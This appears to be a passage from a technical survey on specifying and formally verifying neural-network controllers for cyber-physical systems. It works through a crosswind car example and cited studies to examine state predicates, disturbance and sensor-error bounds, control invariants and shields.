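The form for theorem provers contains the network as a named function without its contents, and states that this function has the network property. The proof about the car can use the statement but cannot inspect the network. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also links the statement to a record of the solver's result. Repeating the verification at every check would be impractical, because Agda users may recheck their work several times a minute and verifying a large network can take hours or days. The record includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the proof fails until the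 solver has run again. The links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra lack this safeguard and take the network property as an assumption.

Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the solver are faithful to the specification, but in 2025 they had not done the same for the export to theorem provers. One of the exported files in the appendix of the 2026 paper may contain an error. The Agda and Imandra files scale a reading as (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file, as printed, has x + 4/8, which adds half a unit to the reading without rescaling it. The brackets may be missing only in print. If they are also missing from the real file, the Rocq proof is still valid, because it holds for any function with the stated property, but its assumption would describe a network with different inputs from the one that Marabou checked.

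### Results for the car

In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues verified the network property with Marabou for their network of over 20,000 nodes and used the result in the Agda proof. The network's weights are all distinct and nonzero, so its size doesn't come from connections that do nothing. They put the improvement over earlier theorem-prover proofs about systems with networks at three orders of magnitude. This is fair as a measure of network size, but the improvement comes mostly from keeping the network out of the theorem prover.

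The 2026 version uses four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) that have different logical foundations and are maintained by different teams, so an error in the argument about the car is now very unlikely. The four proofs add no evidence about the network, because each assumes the network property. The evidence for that property depends on Marabou and on the translation between Marabou and the provers.

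Supporting another theorem prover takes little code compared with the rest of Vehicle. Each of the four needed less than 1,000 lines in the compiler, plus a library on the theorem prover's side, while the parts of Vehicle for training and solvers take about 64,000 lines. Vehicle is still under active development and has no stable version yet.

A comparison in the 2026 paper shows that the car's network was trained without Vehicle's training method, and only the medical device in the same paper uses all three forms of the specification. The car results therefore show that a solver and a theorem prover can share one specification, but not how hard it is to train a network to satisfy a stricter property.

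## Which condition on the state means "on the road"?

The car's theorem defines "on the road" as |p| ≤ 3, where p is the position of a single point. When that point is 3 units from the centre line, half of any real car hangs over the verge. The theorem still counts this as on the road, though no driver would. A theorem prover can't detect the mismatch because it works only with the formula.

### The size and angle of the car

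Suppose the car is 1.8 units wide, so its sides are 0.9 from its centre. The whole car is on the road when |p| + 0.9 ≤ 3, or |p| ≤ 2.1. This leaves the car's centre 30% less room. Wind and sensor error still use up 1.75 units, so the network's tolerance, K, falls by 72%, from 1.25 to 0.35.

The controller y − 2x + 1, which could steer around a pothole, no longer qualifies. Suppose the wind stays still for two steps and then shifts by 1, with sensor errors of 0.25 and −0.25 in the first two steps. The car's centre moves to 0, 0.5 and 2.75. The old predicate holds at every step, but at the third step the side of the car is at 3.65.

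A car that points slightly across the road also takes up more of its width. Let b be half the car's width, l half its length and θ the angle between the car and the road. The outermost corner is then b cos θ + l |sin θ| to the side of the car's centre, and the condition becomes

*|p| + b cos θ + l |sin θ| ≤ 3.*

For a car 4.5 units long and 1.8 wide, the numbers are:

| What has to stay on the road | Furthest the centre may be from the centre line | Network tolerance K |
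|---|---|---|
| The centre point | 3 | 1.25 |
| The whole car, parallel to the road | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| The whole car, turned by up to 5° | 1.91 | 0.16 |
| The whole car, turned by up to 10° | 1.72 | none |

At 10 degrees, no margin remains for error in the network, because even the exact law y − 2x can let the centre drift to 1.75. The last two conditions also need the heading θ, which the car model's state doesn't include. The modeller has to either add θ and an equation for how it changes, or assume a limit on θ and plan for the worst angle within it.

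Published specifications for lane keeping, the driver-assistance function that steers a car within its lane, differ widely on these points. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) limits the car's displacement from the lane centre to 0.9 m and its angle to the lane to 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. The paper relates the 0.9 m to the widths of the lane and car without stating either, but a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.6 m wide would give this limit. If that car is 4.5 m long, its corners can stick out of the lane by about 11 cm when displacement and angle are both at their limits.

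*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser condition. The middle of the rear axle must stay within 2 m of the lane centre, a limit based on typical road and car widths. But in a lane 3.5 m wide, the markings are 1.75 m from the centre, so the middle of the axle could be outside the lane while the condition still holds. The condition also allows headings of up to 90 degrees, at which the car stands across the road. With the 2.8 m wheelbase assumed for one of the paper's controllers, the front axle could then be 4.8 m from the lane centre.

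### Curves and the time between readings

On a curved road, p can no longer be a coordinate on a fixed axis. Its natural replacement is the perpendicular distance from the centre line, as in Nenchev and colleagues' specification. If the centre line is an arc of radius ρ, the road is part of a ring, and a point at distance r from the centre of the bend is on the road when |r − ρ| ≤ 3.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, wrote such a condition for a robot that drives along straight lines and arcs from one waypoint to the next. No robot follows an arc exactly, so they widen each one by a tolerance ε on either side (here ε is a distance from the path and has nothing to do with sensor error). They put the robot at the origin, facing along the x-axis, with the waypoint at (x, y). The curvature k is one over the radius of the arc,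 with a sign for left or right. The condition is

*|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε.*

When k is zero, this reduces to |y| < ε, the condition for a straight road. For any other k, it is equivalent to requiring that the waypoint's distance from the centre of the turn differ from the radius by less than ε. The polynomial form covers both cases with one formula, even though the radius becomes infinite as the path straightens.

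Curves also matter because the car's theorem covers only the positions at each step. If the car moves in a straight line between two points on the road, it stays on a straight road but can cut across the inner edge of a bend. For example, if the inner edge has a radius of 50 and the car is on that edge at two successive steps, 20 units apart, then halfway between them it is about 1 unit off the road. This distance is roughly the square of the step length divided by eight times the radius, so halving the step length reduces it to a quarter.

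A designer can account for the shortcut by making the predicate stricter on the inside of bends, or can prove the property for continuous motion, as Bohrer and colleagues do. They describe the robot's movement with differential equations and show that the invariant holds throughout each control cycle as well as at its end. Daggitt and colleagues say they could have modelled their car this way, but they kept the discrete steps of the 1990 problem.

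### Safe now, and able to stay safe

Suppose the car's sensor is exact and the car, again treated as a point, is standing still at position 3. It is on the road, but a wind shift of 1 at the next step pushes it off before any correction can take effect. The invariant in the car's proof requires |q| ≤ 2, where q = p + v + w is the car's next position if the wind doesn't shift, so it excludes this state.

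With an exact sensor, the car can stay on the road if and only if |p| ≤ 3 and |q| ≤ 2. In any other state, it is off the road or can be blown off at the next step. So at position 3, the car must already be moving inwards by at least 1 per step. These states form a control invariant set, which means that from every state in the set, some control action keeps the system in it.

Making this smaller set the predicate would make it depend on how strongly the wind can shift and how quickly the car responds, but the driver's requirement depends on neither. If the designers put |p| ≤ 3 in the theorem and the smaller set in the proof, a reader can check the requirement without knowing anything about the controller.

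Cruise control shows the difference between the two sets. Xu and colleagues require the distance to the car in front to be at least 1.8 seconds' travel plus 0.1 m, which is 39.7 m at 22 m/s. Suppose a car doing 22 m/s is exactly this far behind a car doing 15 m/s. The distance between them shrinks by 7 m each second. The following car may brake at no more than a quarter of gravitational acceleration, so even its hardest permitted braking reduces the required distance by only about 4.4 m each second (ignoring air drag). The car therefore breaks the rule immediately, even though it satisfied the rule a moment before. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues add a further distance that depends on the speeds of both cars.

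In Nenchev and colleagues' work, the lane condition is the same at every speed, but the set of states from which the car can meet it shrinks considerably as speed rises. They compute thirteen versions of this set for speeds between 1 and 130 km/h and check whether a controller, starting from any state in the set, keeps the car in the set one step later. They tested three lane-keeping controllers, none of them neural. Only one passed as first tuned, and another passed after they doubled one of its settings. The failures occurred at fairly high speed, with the car at a marked angle to the lane. In each case, some steering command would have kept the car in the set, so the controller was at fault rather than the starting state.

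### Lane keeping needs an assumption about speed

Nenchev and colleagues point out that lane keeping cannot guarantee on its own that a car stays in its lane on a curve at every speed. Tyres can supply only so much sideways force, which limits the speed to

*v ≤ √(gμ/κ),*

where g is gravitational acceleration, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and κ the curvature. With their value of 0.8 for μ, the limit is 130 km/h on a curve of radius 167 m and 26 km/h on their tightest curve, which has a radius of under 7 m. A lane-keeping controller steers but has no control over speed. If the car enters the tight curve at 60 km/h, no steering command will save it.

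The solution is a contract between components. Lane keeping guarantees its part of the predicate assuming the speed is within limits, and cruise control must guarantee that it is. The contract uses a fixed friction coefficient. If a wet road halves it, the highest safe speed on the tight curve drops to 18 km/h, but the contract still allows 26 km/h.

Nenchev and colleagues prove safety only at sampling instants, which are 0.2 seconds apart. They say the proof carries over to continuous motion because their conversion from continuous to discrete time is exact, but the conversion only gives the right state at each instant and doesn't show that the predicate holds in between. The omission is minor, because a car that respects the friction limit has a sideways acceleration below 7.9 m/s², which in 0.2 seconds can carry it at most about 4 cm past the 2 m boundary and back.

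In Xu and colleagues' contract, lane keeping and cruise control each rely on the other's guarantee. Lane keeping assumes a speed between 15 and 30 m/s. It guarantees the limits on displacement and angle, as well as a sideways velocity of at most 1 m/s and a turning rate of at most 0.3 radians per second. Cruise control needs the last two limits because the product of sideways velocity and turning rate appears in the equation for the car's forward acceleration. It assumes that this product is at most 0.3 m/s² and guarantees the speed range. The argument is not circular, because both guarantees hold at the start and each lasts as long as the other, so neither can be the first to fail.

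The predicate includes turning rate because another component relies on it. The goal of staying in the lane would not by itself be a reason to include it.

### Location, heading and speed at a waypoint

A vehicle that reaches a waypoint too fast, or facing the wrong way, may be unable to reach the next one. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues) therefore specifies each waypoint for an autonomous ground vehicle by location, heading, maximum speed and margin of error.

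They combine location and heading in one condition. The centres of the tightest circles the vehicle can drive lie to its left and right at a distance R, the minimum turning radius. The vehicle counts as having reached the waypoint when both centres are within 2ε of where they would be if it were exactly at the waypoint and facing the right way. Displacing the vehicle moves both centres in the same direction, while turning it moves them in opposite directions, so the vehicle must be less than 2ε from the waypoint and its heading error φ must satisfy sin(φ/2) < ε/R. In one of their plots, R is 5 and ε is about 0.17, so the location can be off by up to 0.34 and the heading by just under 4 degrees, though not both at once.

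The formulas that Kopylov and colleagues give for "reached" and "safe" omit speed, so a vehicle that races through the waypoint counts as having reached it. The speed limit is in their task description and in the network's training reward, which penalises speeding. By contrast, Bohrer and colleagues' theorem states that the robot's speed is between a lower and an upper limit whenever the robot is within ε of the waypoint, but it doesn't cover the robot's heading there. A robot that never gets near a waypoint would satisfy this condition, so they prove separately that the robot can get there.

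Kopylov and colleagues use a stronger condition, under which a state is safe if the vehicle can still reach the waypoint from it. They prove that in every safe state short of the waypoint, some steering choice keeps the state safe for a while longer. Their first safe set was correct but too small, and it rejected too many of the route planner's waypoints, so they enlarged it and proved the result again. The new set may still be smaller than necessary, because the networks they trained tended towards a more permissive safety condition.

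### Adding time to the condition

"Always on the road" is the simplest way to extend a state predicate over time. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements with more detailed timing. Its formulas describe signals, which are quantities that vary over time. The symbol □ means "at every time from now on", and ◇ with an interval [0, t] means "at some time in the next t seconds". According to Kopylov and colleagues, people use this and similar logics to search for bugs and to monitor systems while they run. If each step of the car lasts one second, a stricter requirement might be

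*□(|p| ≤ 2.1) ∧ □(|p| > 1 → ◇[0,2] |p| ≤ 1).*

The property requires that the whole car always stays on the road and that, whenever its centre is more than 1 unit from the centre line, the centre returns to within 1 unit in at most two seconds.

The logic also assigns each formula a margin, a number that is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. The margin of |p| ≤ 2.1 is 2.1 − |p|. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "within t seconds" takes the largest margin in that interval.

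In the run worked by hand earlier, the car's positions were 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.75. The margins of |p| ≤ 2.1 are 2.1, 1.1, 1.6 and 0.35, so "always" has a margin of 0.35 over these steps, the smallest of the four. This equals the network's tolerance for a car of this width, because the law y − 2x never takes the car further than 1.75 and the tolerance is the remaining distance to 2.1.

The second half of the formula fails for the same law. If the wind shifts by 1 at every step and the sensor always reads 0.25 too low, the car moves to 1 and then 1.5, and settles at 1.25. It never comes back within 1 unit, and the margin is −0.25. The designers would have to relax the bound from 1 to at least 1.25 or change the controller.

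The margin distinguishes a car that clears the edge by a centimetre from one that stays in the middle, which a true-or-false answer doesn't. A program searching for a run that fails can also try to reduce the margin. But the margin becomes hard to interpret when a predicate mixes units. Xu and colleagues' limits include 0.9 m and 0.05 radians. A car that is parallel to the lane has an angle margin of 0.05, so the combined margin is at most 0.05, both at the lane centre and 10 cm from the limit. Dividing each margin by its limit solves this. The combined margin is then 1 at the centre (if the car has no sideways velocity and isn't turning) and about 0.11 near the limit.

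## How should the disturbance be bounded?

The theorem about the car assumes a limit on how far the wind can shift in one step, but not on how strong it can become. Weather forecasts usually give a top wind speed but no limit on how suddenly the wind can reach it. The choice of bound changes what the network has to do, what the car has to be capable of, and which controller is best.

### Speed, rate of change, or both

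Let W now stand for the highest wind speed in either direction, and suppose we know nothing else about the wind. It can then swing from −W to W in a single step, which is a shift of 2W, so the network's tolerance becomes

*K = 3 − 2W − 0.75.*

| What we know about the wind | Largest shift | Network tolerance K | Velocity the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shifts by at most 1 per step | 1 | 1.25 | unlimited |
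| Its speed is at most 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Its speed is at most 2 | 4 | none | – |
| Its speed is at most 10 and it shifts by at most 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 15 |

The network has five times as much tolerance in a wind that can reach 100, provided that wind builds up slowly, as in a wind that never exceeds 1. At W = 2 the formula gives −1.75, and the control law y − 2x does fail, even with an exact sensor. If the wind goes from 0 to −2 and then to 2, the car moves to −2 and then to 4.

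A different controller can handle this wind if it also receives the car's own sideways velocity as an input and always sets that velocity to minus the latest sensor reading. The next position is then the new wind speed minus the last sensor error, which is at most W + 0.25, or 2.25 at W = 2. But this controller fails under the original rate bound, because a wind that climbs to 4 in steps of 1 carries the car to 4. The form of the bound therefore affects both the controller's design and the proof.

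The bounds also depend on the length of a step. Halving the step halves W and quarters the limit on the shift. A wind with W = 2 at one step per second has W = 1 at two steps per second, and the proof for y − 2x then succeeds with only a limit on speed.

A limit on the wind's rate of change alone also works only if the car's velocity is unlimited. Suppose the car's sideways velocity can't exceed 10, and the wind rises by 1 at every step from zero. At step 10 the wind equals the car's top velocity. A controller given the wind's future values could have the car at the far edge by then, at −3, and steer against the wind at top velocity. Over the next four steps the wind would still push the car back by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, to −2, 0, 3 and 7. Every controller therefore loses the car by step 14. The law y − 2x, which doesn't move the car to the far edge in advance, loses it at step 12.

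A car with a velocity limit therefore needs a limit W on the wind speed too, and the invariant shows how much velocity is enough. Since q = p + v + w, the velocity is v = q − p − w. The invariant keeps q within 2 and p within 3, so the velocity never exceeds W + 5. If the car can reach this velocity in both directions, it never has to exceed its limit, and the old proof applies unchanged. With a top velocity of 10, the proof covers winds of up to 5. A lower top velocity may be enough (y − 2x needs only W + 2.5), but no controller can work with less than W, because a steady wind at full strength would eventually push the car off.

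### Putting the disturbance in the state

Because the wind speed is part of the car's state, the environment chooses only the shift. The same device works for other disturbances. In general, suppose a disturbance w affects a system through x′ = f(x, u, w), where x is the rest of the state and u is the controller's action. The modeller adds w to the state with the equation

*w′ = w + d, where |d| ≤ Δ,*

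and lets the environment choose d. A limit on the rate of w has now become a limit on the size of d.

A limit on the disturbance's size is useful because many theorems and tools assume one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using a leading network verifier for control problems, includes a theorem of this kind. The disturbance may take any value in a fixed box, meaning each component has a lower and an upper limit, and the theorem gives conditions under which the system stays in a given region for every value in the box.

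The device can also be applied twice, by putting the shift in the state and limiting only how fast the shift changes. This limit would be too weak for the car. Under the law y − 2x with an exact sensor, the car's position after each step equals the latest wind shift. If the shift can grow slowly without limit, the car leaves the road as soon as the shift passes 3. A controller for such a wind would need more than two readings to detect that the shift is growing.

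### Bounds that depend on the state

If the wind's speed and its shifts are both limited, the permitted shifts depend on the current speed. For example, a wind already blowing at the maximum speed W can only hold or weaken. This is a simple case of a state-dependent bound, which assigns to each state x a set D(x) of disturbances allowed in that state.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses such a bound for a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that learns to fly up and down without hitting the floor or ceiling. The model has two state variables, altitude and vertical velocity. The disturbance is the difference between the quadrotor's real acceleration and the model's prediction, which the paper treats as an unknown but fixed function of the state. The bound D(x) is used to compute a safe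 set, the largest control invariant set between the floor and the ceiling. Inside this set, a learning algorithm may apply any control. At the boundary, a precomputed safe controller takes over.

A larger D(x) covers more disturbances but leaves the learning algorithm less room. Suppose full thrust slows a fall by 5 m/s². A quadrotor falling at 2 m/s then needs 0.4 m to stop. If a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² could act against the thrust, the safe controller has to allow 0.57 m, and the learning algorithm can't use the extra 0.17 m. If the bound is too low, the quadrotor can hit the floor even from a state that was computed to be safe.

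In one experiment, the learning algorithm started with all its settings at zero, so the quadrotor fell. With a uniform disturbance limit of 1.5 m/s² in both directions, the safe controller caught it above the floor and kept intervening while the algorithm learned. The quadrotor never crashed, and after about a minute it roughly followed its intended path.

Fisac and colleagues also show that the bound needn't hold at every state. A vehicle that moves continuously can leave a region only by crossing its boundary. If the safe controller can keep the vehicle inside a region under every disturbance in D(x), the real disturbance only has to lie in D(x) on that region's boundary. This result doesn't apply to the car model, because a single step can take the car from well inside a region to well outside it.

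In that work the disturbance depends only on the state, which suits aerodynamic effects near the floor better than gusts. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, let the disturbance vary with time too, as long as its size stays below a known function Δ(x) of the state. They train one network as the controller and a second to compute a Lyapunov function V, a quantity similar to stored energy that should fall as the system approaches its target. V has to fall for every permitted disturbance, but at a given state a disturbance can raise V's rate of change by at most Δ(x) times the sensitivity of V to the disturbance. Requiring the undisturbed rate plus this product to be negative gives one inequality per state, which a program can check over the whole region without trying individual disturbances.

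The conclusion is weaker than it would be without disturbances. The system stays in a certain region and ends up near the target, but it need not settle at the target, just as the car can't settle on the centre line in a changing wind. Wei and colleagues tested their method in simulation on six systems, including a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, and took Δ(x) as given in all of them.

### Errors that count as disturbances

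The network's deviation from the ideal control law counts toward the car's disturbance budget in the same way as wind. A network that deviates by up to 0.4 in a wind that shifts by up to 1 is no worse than the ideal law in a wind that shifts by up to 1.4.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) base their method in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* on this idea. In model predictive control, a program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. This can be too slow on small hardware, so they train a network to imitate the program. They decide in advance how far the network's action may differ from the program's, calculate the largest change this could cause in the next state, and add a bound for outside noise. They design the program to withstand the total, so its safety guarantee also holds for any network that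 stays within the chosen limit.

This makes the permitted region smaller, because the program has to keep its planned states further from the limits at later steps. If a difference between two states can grow by a factor of up to L in one step, the margin after n steps is (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) times the margin after one. For L = 1.2 and ten steps, the margin is about 26 times as large. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that, in extreme cases, the margins can leave the program with no permitted plan.

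They also have to show that the network keeps to its allowance. The car's designers used a solver for this, whereas Alsmeier and colleagues rely on dense training data. Between two nearby states, neither the program's action nor the network's can change by more than a certain amount, so a network that is accurate at one state is nearly as accurate close by. Suppose that the network may stray by 0.25, that it strays by at most 0.05 at the training points, and that the difference between program and network grows by at most 10 per unit of distance. Every state then has to lie within 0.02 of a training point. For a state with four components, each between 0 and 1, even an efficient grid needs 25 points in each direction, or 390,625 in all. (Their own example, a simulated chemical reactor, has four components.)

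The guarantee also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as the state itself. Alsmeier and colleagues say that the spacing of the data has to be chosen heuristically because these regions can have any shape. The designer must also supply the limits on how fast the actions change. If those limits are wrong, the network may deviate by more than the program was designed to withstand.

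Errors in the world model can use up the budget quickly. Suppose the car's steering delivers up to 10% more or less than the controller requests. The largest correction under y − 2x is 9.75, so the steering error can reach 0.975 even if the network makes no error. The network's tolerance falls from 1.25 to 0.25. This is pessimistic, because steering that is 10% too strong at one step will probably be 10% too strong at the next. A disturbance bound ignores this regularity and allows the error to change at every step in whatever way does most harm.

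### Where the numbers come from

Physics gives the most certain bounds, but they often allow far more than happens in practice. In *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) studied an automated car that changes lanes in front of a human-driven car. The automated car has to avoid a collision, stay within the two lanes and complete the change in a set time. They first assumed only that the human driver's acceleration was physically possible. A search program soon found a failure in which the human driver speeds up and blocks the lane change. This is physically possible, but real drivers seldom do it at every opportunity.

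Another approach is to start from the requirement and work out which bound would be sufficient. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two cars approach a crossing of width C on different roads, each at a distance D from it. The automated car, driving at speed v, leaves the crossing after (D + C)/v, and the other car, with top speed u, arrives after D/u at the earliest, so they can't meet if (D + C)/v < D/u. (The inequality in the paper has the two speeds the wrong way round.) With D = 50 m, C = 10 m and v = 12 m/s, it is enough for the other car to stay below 10 m/s. Someone still has to check whether other cars do stay below that speed.

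For the lane change, Chen and colleagues combine the two questions in a loop:

1. A search program looks for a run that violates the requirement while the other driver stays within the current bound.
2. If it finds one, moments from that run become examples of behaviour to exclude.
3. A classifier draws a new bound that excludes as many of these as it can, but must keep every moment recorded from real drivers inside.
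4. The search starts again with the new bound.

The records came from a database of more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. After four rounds, the search found no more failures. The result is a limit on the other driver's acceleration that varies with the distance, relative speed and heading of the cars.

The rule about recorded behaviour protects against adjusting the assumption until the controller passes. When Chen and colleagues removed collision avoidance from the controller, the search still found a crash that the bound couldn't exclude. But the bound is much less certain than one from physics, because it holds only with a stated probability, and only if the recorded moments are independent samples of the driving that the car will meet. Successive moments from one journey are not independent, and people may react differently to an automated car. "Verified" also has a weak meaning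 here, because the search program samples randomly and can miss a failure.

The classifier takes a single moment as input, so it can learn a limit on the rate of change only if the state includes the previous value. For the car in the crosswind, a record of individual wind speeds would give a value for W, but a limit on the shift would require pairs of successive speeds.

A system can also collect its own data. Fisac and colleagues repeatedly measured the difference between the quadrotor's real and predicted acceleration and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the disturbance and a margin of error at every state. They set D(x) to the range that contained the disturbance with 95% probability at each state considered separately. After ten seconds of flight, there was too little data and the computed safe set was too large. The measurements came close to the edge of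 the bound, the computed confidence in the bound fell below a threshold, and the safe controller kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A new bound based on twenty seconds of data gave a smaller safe set, though still larger than the original cautious one.

To test this check on the bound, they flew a lighter quadrotor with the bound set at 2 m/s², which they said amply covered the flight model's errors, and then switched on a fan near the floor. Without the check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, although the safe controller was working as designed. With the check, it detected the discrepancy and avoided the area for the rest of the flight. The theory did not guarantee this outcome, because the version of the check that ran in real time only gives assurances about the current state. But the test shows that a bound with a generous margin can still fail when a disturbance was not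 anticipated.

### Narrowing the bound during operation

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, object that guarantees based on Gaussian processes depend on assumptions that are hard to check. They too let the system learn about its surroundings, but they leave the bound as a symbol, so that one proof covers every value it might take. The proof justifies a shield, a program that overrides a learned controller whenever the shield can't show that the proposed action is safe.

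In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. Let f(x) be the acceleration that the slope adds at position x. The designers know that f never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre of track. If the brakes decelerate the train at a rate of B on level track, the shield can always assume a braking rate of at least B − F. It can often assume a higher rate by keeping an upper bound y on f at the train's current position. Between measurements, y grows by k for every metre travelled, because the slope could be getting steeper. This is the technique from the car model again, with the bound itself as a state variable.

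For example, a train at 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², F = 0.5 m/s² and k = 0.0005 m/s² per metre has to allow 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 m to stop if it uses only F. If the train has just established that the track is level here, the slope can add at most 0.0005 × 400 = 0.2 m/s² before the train stops. The braking rate is then at least 0.8 m/s², so 250 m is enough. After another 100 m at the same speed without a measurement, y has grown to 0.05 m/s² and the train has to allow 267 m.

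Feng and colleagues require that tightening the bound never removes a state from those the invariant permits. Without this rule, a train could be in a safe state until new information about the track tightened the bound, after which the proof would no longer guarantee that the train could stop.

The measurements are noisy, so every bound derived from them could be wrong. The designers set a total probability of failure, perhaps one in a million, and each new bound uses up part of it. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise, but measurements from further back are less informative about the slope here. The program may choose which measurements to average based on where the train took them but not on their values, since it could otherwise keep only the most favourable ones. The designers must still know F, k and the size of the noise in advance. If the track steepens faster than k allows,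 the bound is invalid however many measurements the train takes.

### The largest disturbance a controller tolerates

We can also fix the controller and find how large the bound can be, rather than fixing the bound and looking for a proof. The exact law y − 2x tolerates a wind shift Δ and sensor error ε if and only if Δ + 3ε ≤ 3. The largest wind shift it tolerates therefore depends on the sensor error. It is 2.25 when ε = 0.25 and 3 when the sensor is exact.

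*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a learned controller's tolerance as the largest set of deviations from normal conditions, such as wind, under which every run still meets the specification. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that approximates such a set for linear systems with known equations. For a network controlling a simulated system whose equations they don't use, they consider the exact computation intractable and instead search for the smallest deviation that causes a failure. An outer search proposes a deviation, and an inner search looks for a run that fails under it.

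One of the six test systems is a simulated car that must stay between two boundaries without going too fast. The deviations change how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. A search with an existing tool found a failure at a distance of 0.191 from normal conditions. The two-layer search found one at 0.161, and a refined version found one at 0.156. For another simulated car, which drives in a circle, the three figures were 0.143, 0.102 and 0.068. In two of the other systems, the refinement made the result slightly worse. Each figure is only an upper limit on what the controller tolerates. The weakest search made the circling car seem about twice as tolerant as the best one did, and a better search might lower the figure further.

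A proof gives a lower bound on the same quantity. Suppose Marabou can show that the output of the crosswind car's network always stays within 0.4 of y − 2x. With the usual sensor, the car then stays on the road for wind shifts of up to 2.25 − 0.4 = 1.85. If a search finds a run that leaves the road with shifts of up to 2.1, the network's true limit lies between 1.85 and 2.1. Better searches and proofs narrow this range.

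The gap can be large when the method of proof is crude. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a network together with its certificate, feed counterexamples back into the training, and then verify the result. The sets of states in which their guarantee holds despite disturbances and model uncertainty had up to 78 times the volume of those from a standard approach based on matrix inequalities. A designer who gets a disappointingly small safe set may therefore not need to assume a milder disturbance.

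## How should sensor error be bounded, especially when a network does the sensing?

The bound on the car's sensor limits only the size of each error, so it covers a sensor that always reads 0.2 too high as well as one with random noise. It doesn't cover readings that arrive late, freeze or go missing, because the error can then be as large as the distance the car has moved in the meantime.

One missing reading can be enough to lose control of the car. Suppose the controller is y − 2x, every reading that arrives is exact, and the software repeats the previous reading when one is missing. The wind shifts by −1, then by 1, and then holds. The first shift takes the car to −1, and the controller returns a correction of 2. The second takes it to 1, but that reading is lost, so the controller receives −1 again. It returns a correction of 1, which steers the car further outwards, to 4. The repeated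 reading was wrong by 2, eight times the bound. A sensor that froze for one step, or delivered that reading one step late, would produce the same run.

A designer who expects lost readings therefore has to model them, for example by letting the environment withhold a limited number. With y − 2x that limit would have to be zero, so a car that may lose readings would need a different controller or more frequent readings.

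### Errors that follow a pattern

The bound of 0.25 also allows sequences of errors that many sensors never produce, such as the alternating errors in the run worked by hand. Suppose instead that successive errors differ by at most r. The errors contribute −2e′ + e to the car's next heading point q, and this equals −e′ − (e′ − e), which is at most ε + r in size. The network's tolerance becomes

*K = R − Δ − ε − r.*

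With r = 0.05 it is 1.70, compared with 1.25 for the plain bound. The state already contains the previous error, s − p, so the specification needs only one more condition, |e′ − (s − p)| ≤ r. This condition is useful only when r is less than 2ε, since two errors within ε of zero can't differ by more than 2ε.

A known bias helps in a similar way. Suppose every error lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so that the sensor has a bias B of 0.5 and a scatter u of 0.1 on either side. If the designer states only that errors are at most 0.6, the tolerance is 0.2. If the specification includes the lower limit too, the bias counts once and only the scatter counts three times, which leaves 1.2. (The reading stored at the start must have the same bias, or the first step looks like a sudden jump.)

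| What we know about the sensor error | Formula for K | Network tolerance K |
|---|---|---|
| Its size is at most 0.25 | R − Δ − 3ε | 1.25 |
| Its size is at most 0.25 and it changes by at most 0.05 per step | R − Δ − ε − r | 1.70 |
| Its size is at most 0.6 | R − Δ − 3ε | 0.20 |
| It is between 0.4 and 0.6 | R − Δ − B − 3u | 1.20 |
| Its size is at most 0.05 plus 10% of the distance from the centre line | R − Δ − 3(a + bR) | 0.95 |

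In the last row, the error grows with the car's distance from the centre line, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.1. A larger error takes the car further out, which makes the next error larger. The proof shows that the car stays within (Δ + K + 3a)/(1 − 3b) of the centre line. For a network that deviates by up to 0.4, this bound is 2.21, but it would be 1.55 if the error did not grow with distance. If b reaches one third, the proof fails however wide the road is.

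Vision errors often grow with distance. In his thesis, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Hsieh (2023) studied simulated drones that estimate their relative positions by matching features in images of the ground below. He sampled 10,000 relative positions within 20 m and set an upper limit on the error for each range of distances. Beyond about 14 m the errors rose sharply, because the two images overlapped too little to provide the eight matching features the calculation needs. In fog, the limits rose faster with distance. The median error, relative to distance, hardly changed until the fog was thick, but the 75th percentile rose noticeably earlier. An average error is therefore a poor basis for such a bound.

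### Why nobody writes the bound over pixels

When a camera and a neural network replace the position sensor, it is hard to specify which images the network must handle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that, for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, this would mean defining every array of pixels that looks like a runway. Lanes and pedestrians are similarly hard to define by a formula. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision networks, there are about 10 to the power 362,000 possible colour images.

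Limiting how far each pixel may change, as in research on image robustness, doesn't solve the problem of bounding sensor error, because skid marks and changes in light alter many pixels at once in a coordinated way. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also objects that pixel bounds miss how a few underlying quantities produce many real-world effects.

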